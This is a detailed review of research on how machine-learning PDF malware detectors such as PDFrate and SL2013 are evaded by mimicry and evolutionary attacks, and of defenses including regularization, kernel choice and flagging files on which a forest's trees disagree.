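# Defenses against adversarial evasion of PDF malware detectors

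## PDF malware detectors, the attacks that evade them, and how a defense is scored

A PDF malware detector sorts PDF files into malicious and benign, ideally before anyone opens them. Attackers use PDFs because people open documents more readily than programs, and because PDF readers are so complicated that new vulnerabilities appear year after year. *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes PDFs as the most common malicious attachment in phishing campaigns. Some detectors open the file in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what the file does, but this can take several seconds per file. A static detector reads the file without running it. Since about 2012, researchers have built static detectors with machine learning. They turn each of several thousand labeled files into a list of numbers, called features, and fit a classifier that predicts the labels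 of files it has not seen.

These detectors do very well on ordinary test files but badly against evasion attacks, in which an attacker changes a malicious file until a trained detector labels it benign, while keeping the file harmful. Šrndić and Laskov's detector, described in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* (2013), missed 44 of 38,207 malicious files and raised 10 false alarms on some 90,000 benign ones, at about 28 milliseconds per file. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, point out that trivial edits, such as adding invisible metadata or making the document longer, defeat detectors with 99% test accuracy, and that an edit of this sort also got past Gmail's scanner. Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, automated the search for such edits and got all 500 of their malicious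 files past two of the best-known detectors.

A detector can have high test accuracy and still be easy to evade. Test accuracy measures how often it is right about files from the same pool as its training files, but an attacker can make new ones. Xu and colleagues explain that malicious and benign files differ in many ways unrelated to malice. For instance, malware authors often leave out the author's name because they have no reason to include one. A classifier can rely heavily on that difference, but it stops being useful once an attacker fills in the field.

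### A PDF as a tree of objects

The body of a PDF consists of numbered objects. Many of them are dictionaries, that is, lists of named entries, and the value of an entry can be a number, a piece of text, another dictionary, or a reference to some other object. A PDF reader starts from the root object and follows the references. Here is a small malicious file with four objects, much like the one that Chen and colleagues use as an illustration:

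```
Root (object 1)
├── Type: Catalog
├── OpenAction
│   ├── S: JavaScript
│   └── JS → object 2, the script
│       ├── Length
│       └── Filter
└── Pages → object 3
    ├── Type: Pages
    ├── Count: 1
    └── Kids → object 4, the only page
        ├── Type: Page
        └── Parent → object 3 again
```

When the victim opens the document, the PDF reader finds the OpenAction entry, identifies the action as JavaScript, fetches the script from object 2 and runs it. The script then exploits a flaw in the reader, which can happen even if the page is blank.

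This structure is a graph with loops, because the page's Parent entry points back to object 3. Detector developers reduce it to a tree by searching level by level from the root and keeping the shortest path to each object.

JavaScript in a PDF is a strong but imperfect sign that the file is malicious. In the data of Šrndić and Laskov, 30,157 of the 38,207 malicious files had JavaScript embedded where an existing tool could extract it, against 906 of the benign files. Relying on that tool alone would therefore miss thousands of malicious files and flag hundreds of benign ones. An attacker can also scatter the code through the document's text and assemble it at run time. The developers of the detectors below therefore looked at the whole document and let a classifier learn what distinguishes malicious files from benign ones.

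The attacker cannot change every part of the file. If he deletes the OpenAction entry from the example, nothing triggers the script. But he can freely add pages, fonts and metadata, and he can safely remove some things. Many PDF readers, for example, will decode the script without a correct Length entry. Šrndić and Laskov assumed in their tests that attackers could only add content. Xu and colleagues criticized that assumption, and their attack succeeded without relying on it.

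### PDFrate, SL2013 and Hidost

According to Liu and colleagues, research on PDF malware still builds mainly on two feature designs from 2012 and 2013.

Smutz and Stavrou (2012), in *Malicious PDF Detection using Metadata and Structural Features*, built PDFrate on 202 hand-chosen features: counts of keywords, positions of markers, sizes of images and streams, and metadata such as the number of characters in the author field. PDFrate searches the raw bytes for patterns instead of parsing the document, so a malformed file does not stop it, but it also counts text that no PDF reader would process. In the example it would find one JavaScript marker, one JS marker, one page and no fonts. The font count was the most important feature, presumably because ordinary documents contain text. The classifier is a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, each grown on a random part of the training data, and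 a file's score is the share of trees that classify it as malicious. With the threshold at one half, PDFrate caught 4,990 of 5,000 malicious files in cross-validation and flagged 4 of 5,000 benign ones.

The 2013 detector of Šrndić and Laskov, which later authors call SL2013, does parse the file and uses its structural paths as features. A structural path is the chain of names from the root to an object. The example contains /OpenAction/S, /OpenAction/JS, /Pages/Count and /Pages/Kids/Type, among others. A feature is 1 if the path occurs anywhere in the file and 0 otherwise. Šrndić and Laskov found over 9 million distinct paths in their corpus and kept the 6,087 that occurred in at least 1,000 files. Paths such as /OpenAction/JS and /Names/JavaScript pointed toward malware, while /Metadata and /Pages/Count pointed toward a benign file. Their best version uses a support vector machine with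 a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which fits a curved boundary between the two classes and scores a file by its distance from that boundary.

Hidost is the successor to SL2013. It merges paths that differ in spelling and mean the same thing in a PDF, such as the paths to two fonts with different names. Tong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, worked with a version that has 961 features. (The names are a nuisance in this literature. The "Hidost" that Xu and colleagues attacked is the 6,087-path detector, hence SL2013.)

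Suppose the attacker copies 200 pages from a harmless report into the example file. PDFrate's page count rises from 1 to 201, the font count, object count and file size also increase, and markers shift to new positions. None of these values has a natural limit. Chen and colleagues note that inserting pages can raise the page count to the largest integer the program can store.

Most structural path features do not change when pages are added. The feature /Pages/Kids/Type is 1 whether the file has one page or 201. Only paths that the file lacked before, such as those leading to the new pages' fonts, flip from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues, whose version of the design had 3,514 features, counted 1,195 that could flip if an attacker could insert anything under Pages. That still leaves an attacker a lot of room, but the amount is finite and known, which is why they chose path features when they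 set out to prove properties of a detector.

Both designs leave the traces of the script in place. The attacker hopes the rest of the file will outweigh those traces, so that the classifier labels the file benign.

### The attacks

Tong and colleagues distinguish realizable attacks, which produce an actual altered file, from feature-space attacks, which edit the list of numbers directly. Feature-space attacks are far easier to analyze and to run in bulk, and most general methods for making classifiers robust assume this kind of attack. But the edited numbers may not correspond to any possible file, or may correspond to one whose exploit no longer runs.

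Gradient attacks are feature-space attacks. The attacker, who knows the features, the type of model and its exact parameters, computes how the malice score responds to a small change in each feature, changes the feature that lowers the score most, and repeats. A variant called GD-KDE (gradient descent with kernel density estimation) also pulls the result toward regions with many benign training examples, so that it does not stop at an unusual point just across the boundary. The method needs a score that varies smoothly, as in a support vector machine or a neural network, so it does not apply to a random forest. Chen and colleagues found that an unrestricted gradient attack on their neural networks succeeded on more than 99% of feature vectors, on average. When they converted 495 of the vectors for each network back into PDFs and counted only files that were still malicious, the success rate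 fell to about 6%.

Mimicry adds benign-looking content to a malicious file. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov used a tool called Mimicus to test it on PDFrate, then a public online service. Mimicus compares the malicious file with several benign ones, finds features it can move closer to theirs, and adds decoy markers that PDFrate's pattern matching counts but a PDF reader ignores. It removes nothing, so the file still works. The attacker always knows the features, but scenarios differ in whether he also knows the training data and the type of classifier. Where he does not, he trains a substitute on his own data. Smutz and Stavrou observe in *When a Tree Falls* (2016) that the attacker cannot match the target feature values exactly, because PDFrate's features depend on one another and changing one also changes others.

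In reverse mimicry, the attacker hides a malicious payload in a benign file, changing its structure as little as possible. *Looking at the bag is not enough to find the bomb* (Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto, 2013) introduced the technique with three kinds of payload: an executable program, a second PDF and a script. The attacker needs no knowledge of the particular detector. The attack produces real files, but some don't work in every environment. When Tong and colleagues ran 500 of the script-carrying files in their sandbox, 376 showed malicious behavior.

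EvadeML, the attack of Xu and colleagues, uses an evolutionary search. It generates random variants of a malicious PDF by deleting, inserting and replacing objects, taking new material from benign files. The detector scores each variant, and a sandbox checks whether the exploit still runs. The most promising variants become the parents of the next generation, and the search ends when a variant still works in the sandbox and the detector classifies it as benign. The attacker sees the detector's scores but not the model's internals, and must be able to submit a great many files without the defender reacting. EvadeML became the usual benchmark for defenses because it can delete objects as well as add them, and because every successful variant has been shown to work.

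*Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (Dang, Huang and Chang, 2017) presents EvadeHC, a hill-climbing attack that needs only the detector's label, malicious or benign, and a tool that alters PDFs at random in ways the attacker can't control. EvadeHC builds its own measure of progress from the labels and uses it to guide the search step by step. It produced actual PDFs that evaded PDFrate and Hidost for every file in the evaluation, and it did better than known attacks that see the detector's score. This suggests that a defender gains little by hiding the score.

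MalGAN, by Hu and Tan, attacks a detector using two neural networks. One, the generator, proposes features to add to a malicious example. The other learns to imitate the target detector from its labels, and the generator trains against the imitation, so the attacker has to know the detector's features but not its model. In the original tests, MalGAN reduced the detection rate on its examples from over 90% to zero. It outputs feature vectors rather than files, but Tong and colleagues class it with the realizable attacks because it only adds features, and for a structural detector an attacker can add the corresponding objects to the PDF. That is reasonable for the script in the example, which would survive the additions, but they argued it without building the files.

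### What the scores mean

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign files that a detector labels malicious. Even a small FPR can produce many false alarms, because benign files vastly outnumber malicious ones in real traffic. Smutz and Stavrou ran PDFrate on 100,000 documents from a university network. It caught all 297 malicious files and flagged 243 of the 99,703 benign ones. Its FPR was only 0.24%, but 45% of its alarms were false. A defense that raised the FPR by one or two percentage points would have added roughly 1,000 to 2,000 false alarms.

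Evasion robustness, which Chen and colleagues call estimated robust accuracy, is the share of malicious test files on which a given attack fails. Tong and colleagues measured it by running EvadeML on 100 files. Without any defense, SL2013 scored 16%, Hidost 2%, and a version of PDFrate with a support vector machine 2%. Xu and colleagues had reported 0% for SL2013 because a bug in EvadeML made it score the wrong feature vectors. Tong and colleagues were surprised to find that PDFrate scored 100% once they reduced every feature to zero or nonzero.

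That 100% depends on EvadeML as much as on PDFrate. An attack tries only some of the changes an attacker could make to a file. If one works, the file is evadable, but if none does, a better search might still find one that works. The share of files that resist every attack can therefore be lower than the score against any single attack, but never higher. Xu and colleagues make the same point about their own method.

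The two numbers can differ widely, as they did for SL2013. Šrndić and Laskov tested it by copying all the features of the most benign-looking file they had into 5,000 malicious examples, which they called the "strongest conceivable mimicry attack". The number of files it missed rose from 28 to 30, for an evasion robustness of 99.4%. Three years later, EvadeML evaded it nearly every time.

To get a floor under the true figure one needs a proof. Verified robust accuracy (VRA) is the share of malicious test files for which a verifier can show that the detector keeps its verdict under every change within a stated bound, for instance any insertion under a single entry of the root. The verifier considers a somewhat larger set of changes than the bound allows, because the exact set is too hard to handle, so it sometimes fails to certify a file that is in fact safe. It never certifies one that is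 not. For one detector and one bound, then:

VRA ≤ true robustness ≤ evasion robustness under any one attack

The gap between accuracy under a specific attack and VRA can be very large. Chen and colleagues retrained a neural network on altered examples, then tested it with a gradient attack that could insert content under any one entry of the root. The network still classified 84.6% of files correctly. When the attack could insert content anywhere, that figure rose to 94.7%. The increase can't reflect greater robustness, because the freer attacker could have made every change available to the restricted one. The search did worse with more options. The VRA was 0% in both cases, so the experiment establishes only that the true figure for insertions under one entry lies between 0 and 84.6%. VRA is also limited because it covers only changes inside the bound, and real attackers can make changes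 outside it.

Some attacks succeed on every file if they run long enough. For these, researchers compare how much the attacker had to change, usually by the L0 distance, the number of features whose values differ between the original and the evasive version. This measures effort only roughly. Pasting in the 200 pages from the example is a single edit, but if it adds 40 new paths, the L0 distance is 40, while removing just one path can be enough to break the exploit. Chen and colleagues also report how many edits to the file, such as inserting or deleting an object, an attack needed. They set the bounds for their proofs using subtree distance, the number of subtrees directly under the root that differ between two files.

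Most of these experiments use files from the Contagio archive, an aging public malware collection that M. Parkour put online for researchers. PDFrate's training set came from it and contained 5,000 benign PDFs and 5,000 malicious ones. Of the malicious files, 198 were email attachments from targeted attacks and nearly all the rest were exploits from the web. Tong and colleagues and Chen and colleagues trained and tested on larger selections, with roughly 10,900 and 10,300 malicious files respectively. The 500 files that Xu and colleagues attacked are also from Contagio, and later papers reused them as starting points. Tong and colleagues report that these were the files, out of 10,980 malicious PDFs, whose behavior a sandbox could reliably recognize. Without that filter, researchers couldn't tell an evasive file from a broken one. Chen and colleagues could still confirm the behavior of 495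 of the 500, on virtual machines running Windows XP and Adobe Acrobat Reader 8.1.1.

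## Reshaping the decision boundary, 2013 to 2016

The earliest defenses changed the mathematics of the classifier without changing the training files. They were designed so that the same amount of tampering would lower a file's score by less, or so that a tampered file would have to resemble a benign one much more closely to evade detection. This work began with an attack and came mostly from a group at the University of Cagliari in Italy.

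Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, trained detectors on counts of about 100 PDF keywords, such as /OpenAction and /PageLayout. They took 500 malicious files from Contagio and 500 benign ones from the web, used half for training and half for testing, and set each detector's threshold for a false positive rate of 0.5%. With about 250 benign test files, that is about one false alarm, so the figures are coarse. A gradient attack then added up to 50 keywords to each malicious file and removed none.

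A linear support vector machine (SVM), which gives each keyword a fixed weight and adds up the results, almost always failed after 5 to 10 keyword additions. The attack kept adding the keyword with the largest weight, usually /Linearized, which marks files laid out for fast viewing on the web. An attacker with only 100 files to train a substitute model did nearly as well.

SVMs with an RBF kernel were harder to evade, and neural networks at first seemed much harder still. But the networks' scores were almost flat far from the boundary, so the gradient gave the attack no direction to follow. When Biggio and colleagues added the term that pulls an altered file toward known benign ones (the GD-KDE variant), the attack evaded the networks far more often. The survey *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) credits these experiments with first showing that nonlinear malware detectors were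 vulnerable too.

### How far a budget can lower a linear score

Russu, Demontis and colleagues (2016), in *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks*, argued that the right defense for a linear detector depends on how the attacker's effort is measured. Russu (2017), in *Secure Machine Learning against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, a doctoral thesis, sets out the derivation. A linear detector computes

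g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

where the x's are the feature values, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. It labels the file malicious if g(x) is zero or more. Suppose the attacker changes each feature xⱼ by δⱼ. The score then falls by −(w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …), which can't exceed the sum of the products |wⱼ||δⱼ|. Replacing every |wⱼ| with the largest of them gives

fall in score ≤ (largest |wⱼ|) × (|δ₁| + |δ₂| + …)

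The last factor is the L1 norm of the change, which for keyword counts is the number of keywords added or removed. The largest absolute weight is the L∞ norm of the weights. If the attacker's budget instead limits the L2 norm of the change (the square root of the sum of squared changes), a similar argument gives the L2 norm of the weights as the multiplier. In general, the score can fall by at most the budget times the *dual norm* of the weights, which is the greatest fall that a change of size one could cause. L1 and L∞ are duals of each other, and L2 is its own dual.

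Two hypothetical detectors use four keywords common in benign files. Both have b = 6, so a malicious file with none of the keywords scores 6.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | −2, 0, 0, 0 | −1, −1, −1, −1 |
| L∞ norm of the weights | 2 | 1 |
| L2 norm of the weights | 2 | 2 |
| Score after the best attack with an L1 budget of 4 | −2 (benign) | 2 (malicious) |
| Score after the best attack with an L2 budget of 4 | −2 (benign) | −2 (benign) |

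With an L1 budget of 4, the attacker can evade A by adding the first keyword four times. Against B, four additions lower the score by only 4, whichever keywords the attacker picks. An L2 budget of 4 allows eight additions, two of each of B's keywords, because the square root of 2² + 2² + 2² + 2² is 4. This is enough to evade B as well. Spreading the weights therefore helps against sparse attacks, which concentrate changes on a few features, but does nothing here against dense attacks, which make small changes to all of them.

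Regularization, a penalty on the size of a detector's weights, can make training favor a few large weights or many small ones. The standard SVM penalizes the L2 norm, which can be the same for both. An infinity-norm SVM penalizes the L∞ norm and so favors many small weights. An L1 penalty is popular because it sets most weights to zero, which reduces the computation needed to run the detector, but the few large weights it favors are easier to evade with a few keywords. Biggio and colleagues had found that their linear SVM failed just as quickly whatever the strength of its L2 penalty, as one would expect if the penalty was on the wrong norm.

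Huan Xu, Caramanis and Mannor also gave a more formal justification in 2009. They proved that, under mild conditions, training an SVM against the worst possible changes to its training files, up to a fixed total size, is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the dual norm. A developer can therefore prepare for those changes without generating any.

The penalty doesn't guarantee that a particular file stays detected. Halving b and every weight halves both the score and the amount it can fall, so the attacker's task is unchanged. To bring the score to zero, he needs a budget of at least g(x) divided by the dual norm, which is 3 keywords for A and 6 for B. A measure of how evenly a detector spreads its weights doesn't include g(x). That may be why Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, found almost no correlation between evenness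 and the number of changes needed for evasion among the 200 linear spam filters they trained.

The Cagliari group compared the penalties on PDFs in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2016). The detectors used counts of 114 keywords, and the group trained them on half of a sample of 500 benign and 500 malicious files. The attack could only add keywords, up to about 80 per file. The group measured performance as the area under the curve of detection rate against FPR, for FPRs up to 10%, which is lenient for a malware detector. The infinity-norm SVM resisted the attack best. According to Russu, its weights were nearly all the same size, so it did little more than add some keyword counts and subtract others. The SVM with an L1 penalty set 91% of its weights to zero.

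An infinity-norm SVM has to store and use every weight, which can be a burden on a phone or an embedded device. The group therefore also tried the octagonal regularizer, a mixture of the L1 and L∞ penalties, which set 69% of the weights to zero. Its weights were less even than the standard SVM's, but it still resisted the attack better, which Russu attributes to the rule that the attacker could only add to a file. An attacker who can't remove a JavaScript keyword, for instance, can't exploit its large positive weight, so only the negative weights need to be small.

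### Enclosing the benign files

A linear detector divides the whole feature space in two, including large regions that contain no training files. If such a region falls on the benign side, an attacker can move a file there without making it resemble any real document. Biggio and colleagues called these regions blind spots and proposed drawing the boundary tightly around the benign training files, so that anything unlike them counts as malicious. They expected this to raise the false positive rate, since some benign files also differ from those in the training set.

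An SVM with a suitable kernel can produce such a boundary. Its score is

g(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + α₂k(x, x₂) + … + b

where x₁, x₂ and so on are training files and the kernel k measures similarity, from 1 for identical files down toward 0 for distant ones. The α's are positive for malicious training files and negative for benign ones. Far away from all the training files every similarity vanishes and only b is left. If b is zero or more, the detector labels such a file malicious, and the attacker has to get close to benign files to succeed. If b is negative, he only has to get away from the malicious ones.

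Choosing a kernel, like choosing a penalty, involves choosing a norm. The RBF kernel is exp(−γ × squared L2 distance), and the Laplacian kernel is exp(−γ × L1 distance), where γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Suppose γ is 0.01 and the attacker adds one keyword 20 times. The L1 distance from the original file is 20, so the Laplacian kernel gives a similarity of 0.82. The squared L2 distance is 400, so the RBF kernel gives only 0.02. Russu therefore recommends the Laplacian kernel against sparse attacks and the RBF kernel against dense ones, with a smaller γ to make the score change more slowly.

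Russu also derives an upper limit on the fall in score for these kernels, but it is only a guide, because the derivation assumes that similarities to training files shrink as the attacker moves away from his starting point. This assumption limits how much the malicious training files' contribution can fall. But similarity to benign files can rise at the same time, as it is meant to in a mimicry attack, and this lowers the score further.

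The other adjustment changes the penalty for errors. SVM training penalizes each file on the wrong side of the boundary, normally by the same amount for both classes. But attackers alter only malicious files, so it makes sense to allow for larger changes to those. Russu cites a result by Katsumata and Takeda that allowing for larger changes to some files is equivalent to penalizing errors on them more heavily. For a linear detector, a heavier penalty for missed malicious files pushes the boundary away from them and into the benign region, which causes more false alarms. When Russu held the FPR at 1% in tests on handwritten digits and spam, unequal penalties brought only a slight gain.

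For kernel detectors, the analysis instead favors a lower penalty for malicious files. The penalty for a file also caps the size of its α, so lowering it limits how much an attacker can reduce the score by moving away from malicious files. Russu concedes that no general rule follows, and chose the penalties by testing settings on validation files, with and without a simulated attack. Evasive examples therefore influenced the settings, but not the training itself. The search was slow, which partly undermines the group's aim of building secure detectors that take no more computation to train than ordinary ones.

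Russu tested the kernel detectors on PDFs from the Lux0R collection, which contains 12,592 malicious and 5,234 benign files, all with embedded JavaScript. The features count calls to particular JavaScript functions. Each run used 5,000 files for training and 5,000 for testing, and the attacker could add up to 100 calls. At an FPR of 1%, a Laplacian SVM with unequal costs caught more of the altered files than one with a separate γ for each class, and both caught more than the plain Laplacian SVM. Russu presents the results only as curves, so the size of the gain and any loss on unaltered files are hard to state exactly.

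Random forests have no kernel to adjust, so Russu enclosed the benign files by combining a forest with a one-class SVM, which learns from benign files alone, and training another one-class SVM on the two scores. The test again used Lux0R files, with 70% for training. The attack copied calls from up to 50 benign files into each malicious file. At an FPR of 0.2%, the forest alone was considerably vulnerable, while the combination was much more secure and did about as well as the forest on unaltered files. The forest gave the altered files scores close to those of benign files, but the one-class SVM flagged them as abnormal because they had so many added calls. An attack that added fewer calls, chosen to evade the one-class SVM, would have been a harder test.

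### Counting the attacker's effort when choosing features

Developers often discard features to make a detector faster, and usually judge the remaining features by accuracy alone, which can make evasion easier. If two keywords nearly always appear together in benign files, the second adds little accuracy, so the developer drops it. The detector then places on one keyword the weight it could have spread over both, as in detector A above.

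Zhang and colleagues proposed choosing the set of features that maximizes

G + λS

where G is the detector's accuracy on unaltered files, S is the average number of changes a malicious file needs to evade it, and λ sets how much the second matters. To find S they attack the detector. In their PDF experiment they started with all 114 keywords, tried removing each in turn, retrained and attacked the detector each time, and made the removal that left G + λS highest. Then they repeated the process on the remaining keywords. Getting down to 23 keywords this way takes 6,279 candidate sets, each with five rounds of cross-validation. Ordinary selection of this type tries just as many sets, but without the attacks. Zhang and colleagues consider the extra time acceptable because selection happens before deployment.

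Their collection held 5,591 benign and 5,993 malicious PDFs, but each of the ten runs used only 1,000 of them, half for training. The detector was an SVM with an RBF kernel, the attacker could add up to 50 keywords, and the FPR was 1%. On average, the new method detected more of the altered files than ordinary selection did, with no significant loss of accuracy on unaltered ones. But few of the differences were statistically significant against an attacker who knew the detector exactly, which is the most important case for judging a defense. The results varied a lot from run to run, as expected when an FPR of 1% means two or three benign files. Against an attacker who had to train a substitute, the gains were significant with 23, 46 and 68 selected keywords, once the attacker added more than three.

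The method worked mainly by keeping keywords that are more frequent in malicious files. An attacker who can only add keywords can't bring those counts down to benign levels. Tong and colleagues later looked for features that an attacker can't remove without breaking the exploit. Whether using fewer features helps or hurts robustness remained unsettled. *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection* (2018) cites contradictory findings. One group reported that compressing the features into fewer combined ones improved robustness, while others reported that selecting a subset reduced it.

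### Altered numbers instead of altered files

In all these PDF experiments, the researchers changed feature values and did not test working malicious files. Biggio and colleagues thought an attacker could easily raise the matching counts in real files by inserting comments, new pages or harmless OpenAction code. That is plausible for additions, so their attack is a credible warning.

These simulated attacks give much weaker support for the defenses, because real attackers have more freedom. Pasting in a 200-page report adds at least 200 keywords, well above the limits of 50 to 100 in these tests. Forcing an attacker to add twice as many keywords hardly makes evasion harder if he can copy them in bulk. Attackers can also delete objects, as EvadeML does, so they can sometimes lower a high count of suspicious keywords. A curved boundary is not enough by itself either, since SL2013 had one and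 EvadeML still got most files past it. Tong and colleagues later tested directly whether defenses built in feature space hold against real files.

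## Flagging files on which an ensemble disagrees, 2016

Charles Smutz and Angelos Stavrou, who built PDFrate, accepted that some verdicts would be wrong and looked for a way to identify them, whereas the Cagliari group had tried to make verdicts harder to change. A split vote among the trees in PDFrate's random forest suggests that a verdict may be wrong, but under the usual majority rule a file gets the same verdict whether 51% or 99% of the trees agree. In *Discerning Machine Learning Degradation via Ensemble Classifier Mutual Agreement Analysis*, Smutz and Stavrou (2015) proposed a third verdict, "uncertain", for files on which the vote is split. An analyst or a slower program then examines those files. The next year they tested the method on more data in *When a Tree Falls*.

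### Why the trees disagree

PDFrate's trees learn from different files. They also rely on different features, because the training algorithm considers only 42 of the 202 features, chosen at random, at each branching point. This makes little difference for a file that resembles the training files. If most malicious files have JavaScript and few fonts, a tree that checks the fonts will usually reach the same verdict as one that checks for JavaScript.

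Suppose an attacker adds 40 decoy font markers to the four-object file from the first section. Hardly any training file combines so many fonts with a single page and a script that runs on opening, so the trees have to extrapolate. Trees that rely on fonts vote benign, while trees that rely on JavaScript vote malicious. Smutz and Stavrou compared the first 25 trees across nine kinds of attack and found that nearly all of them did better than average on some attacks and worse on others. This suggests that a developer couldn't simply keep a few trees that resist every attack.

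They measure mutual agreement as

A = 2|v − 0.5|

where v is the share of trees that vote malicious. A is 1 if the trees are unanimous and 0 if they split evenly. Another way to get the same number is to cancel each vote against an opposing one and count the share left over. A file is uncertain if A is below 0.5, which means that between 25% and 75% of the trees vote malicious.

Suppose 960 of the 1,000 trees vote malicious on the original file, so v is 0.96, A is 0.92, and the verdict is malicious. After the attacker adds the font markers, only 400 vote malicious. A majority vote would pass the file as benign, but A is 2 × |0.4 − 0.5| = 0.2, so the new rule labels it uncertain. To get a benign verdict, the attacker has to switch another 150 trees to benign.

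The method fails when an altered file closely matches benign files on the features the trees use, because the trees then agree on the wrong classification. Smutz and Stavrou call this strong mimicry and concede that their method misses it. How well the defense works therefore depends on how hard strong mimicry is to achieve.

### A test on network traffic

To represent ordinary traffic, Smutz and Stavrou used 110,000 PDFs that a network monitor had captured from web and email. They set aside 10,000 at random for retraining and tested on the other 100,000, of which 273 were malicious. The labels came from antivirus engines that scanned the files months later, so any malware the engines still missed would count as benign.

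The tested forests used three kinds of training data. One forest used the 10,000 Contagio files. Another used the University set, an unpublished collection of more than 100,000 documents. The rest used the Contagio files plus some or all of the 10,000 local files.

| Training data | Benign files labeled malicious by majority vote | Benign files uncertain | Benign files still labeled malicious | Malicious files uncertain |
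|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contagio | 243 | 1,611 | 40 | 19 |
| University | 150 | 455 | 55 | 0 |
| Contagio + 200 flagged local files | 38 | 209 | 12 | 21 |
| Contagio + all 10,000 local files | 53 | 182 | 5 | 18 |

None of these forests confidently classified a malicious file as benign. According to the paper's conclusion, only 0.2% of the files were uncertain, and setting them aside cut the FPR from 0.053% to 0.005% and raised the detection rate from 95% to 100%. These figures all come from the forest in the last row. With Contagio data alone, 1.6% of the files were uncertain.

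The rise in the detection rate is less impressive than it sounds, because the Contagio and University forests had already caught all 273 malicious files by majority vote. Adding the local files, only 24 of which were malicious, to the training data pushed the vote for 14 malicious test files just below half, and the uncertain verdict kept these from being counted as missed. The 100% detection rate also excludes the 18 malicious files in the uncertain group, which an analyst would still have to separate from 182 benign ones.

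That second look accounts for most of the added work, since the forest has to count the votes anyway. In *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*, a sandbox run took about 45 seconds. At that rate, one virtual machine would need two and a half hours for the 200 uncertain files in the last row and about 20 hours for the 1,630 in the first. Either is manageable for a single network. A mail provider with far more traffic would need proportionally more machines and would have to hold back uncertain messages until their sandbox runs finished.

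The uncertain files were also useful for training. The Contagio forest gave 200 of the 10,000 local files a score above 25%, which made them uncertain or malicious. Smutz and Stavrou added only these 200 to the training set, correctly labeled, and got nearly the same improvement as from adding all 10,000. The number of benign test files with a confident benign verdict rose from 98,076 to 99,506, against 99,540 with the full set. Adding 7,500 randomly chosen local files gave 99,502. An analyst had to label 200 files instead of thousands. But the training and test files came from the same network and the same collection, so the experiment doesn't show how long the improvement would last or whether it would carry over to another network.

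The 2015 report includes a harder test on files uploaded to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines. Smutz and Stavrou took 500 benign and 500 malicious PDFs from each of the 12 months after they last retrained the University forest. That forest's verdicts were uncertain for 3.7% of the files, compared with about 18.9% for the Contagio forest, whose training files were nearly three years older. The Contagio forest also confidently classified 841 of the 6,000 malicious files (14%) as benign. Smutz and Stavrou saw no sign that anyone had designed these files to evade PDFrate, so most of the trees can evidently misclassify unfamiliar malware even when the attacker isn't trying to evade them.

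They also proposed using the share of uncertain files to estimate a detector's error rate without knowing the right labels. For the Contagio forest, the estimate was 18.9% and the true error rate was 18.1%. The estimate was this close partly by luck, because the forest's 851 errors outside the uncertain band nearly canceled out the 947 files inside it that a majority vote would have classified correctly. For the University forest, the estimate was about twice the true rate of 1.9%.

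### Replaying earlier attacks

Smutz and Stavrou tested the method on deliberate evasion by using the attack tool Mimicus to recreate the mimicry attacks of Šrndić and Laskov, with 100 malicious files per scenario. They also obtained the reverse mimicry files of Maiorca and colleagues and randomly chose 100 for each kind of payload. The table gives the number of files out of 100 that passed as benign, first by majority vote and then with the uncertain band.

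| Attack | Contagio forest, majority | Contagio forest, with band | University forest, majority | University forest, with band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicry, attacker knows only the features | 72 | 2 | | |
| Mimicry, also knows the classifier type | 85 | 7 | | |
| Mimicry, also knows the training data | 74 | 10 | | |
| Mimicry, knows all three | 95 | 33 | 84 | 7 |
| Reverse mimicry, embedded program | 99 | 77 | 4 | 0 |
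| Reverse mimicry, embedded PDF | 100 | 93 | 100 | 81 |
| Reverse mimicry, injected script | 97 | 30 | 22 | 0 |

The improvement against mimicry is large. An attacker who knew everything about the Contagio forest got 33 files through instead of 95, and one who lacked the training data or the classifier type got at most 10 through. Smutz and Stavrou also ran the first attacker's files against the University forest, whose training data the attacker didn't know, and only 7 passed. They conclude that operators should keep their training data secret.

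One likely reason the votes split is that Mimicus could alter only some of the features. According to the 2015 report, it reproduced 135 of PDFrate's 202 features and could change only 68. Trees that relied on the other features could still vote malicious. An attacker who rebuilt the document properly, instead of adding decoy markers near the end of the file, could change more features.

The choice of starting files probably also favored the defense. All 100 came from the Contagio forest's training set, and before the attack the forest classified every one as malicious with high confidence. New malware might start with a lower score. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* reports that evasion took more effort for files with higher PDFrate scores.

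Reverse mimicry with an embedded PDF defeated both forests for a different reason. The malicious document sits inside a compressed stream that PDFrate doesn't unpack, so the features describe only the harmless outer document, and no way of counting the votes can make up for that. The remedy is to extract the embedded file and scan it separately. Smutz and Stavrou extracted the embedded PDF, which was the same in all the test files, and the two forests scored it 97.6% and 100%. They note that organizations usually run PDFrate inside a larger system that does this unpacking.

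The University forest did much better on the other two kinds of reverse mimicry, but the comparison may not be fair. Maiorca and colleagues had submitted their files to the public PDFrate website before Smutz and Stavrou retrained the University forest, so its training data may have included those files or similar ones.

### How wide to make the band

The operator can change the 50% threshold for A. A higher threshold widens the band, which catches more evasive files but also marks more benign files as uncertain. Smutz and Stavrou measured this trade-off for the University forest, using the 100,000 network documents and the set of mimicry files of which 7 had passed.

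| Threshold for A | Share of votes that counts as uncertain | Benign files uncertain | Benign files still labeled malicious | Mimicry files that pass, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 0% | 0.150% | 84 |
| 20% | 40–60% | 0.147% | 0.103% | 31 |
| 30% | 35–65% | 0.256% | 0.083% | 12 |
| 50% | 25–75% | 0.456% | 0.055% | 7 |
| 80% | 10–90% | 1.27% | 0.026% | 0 |
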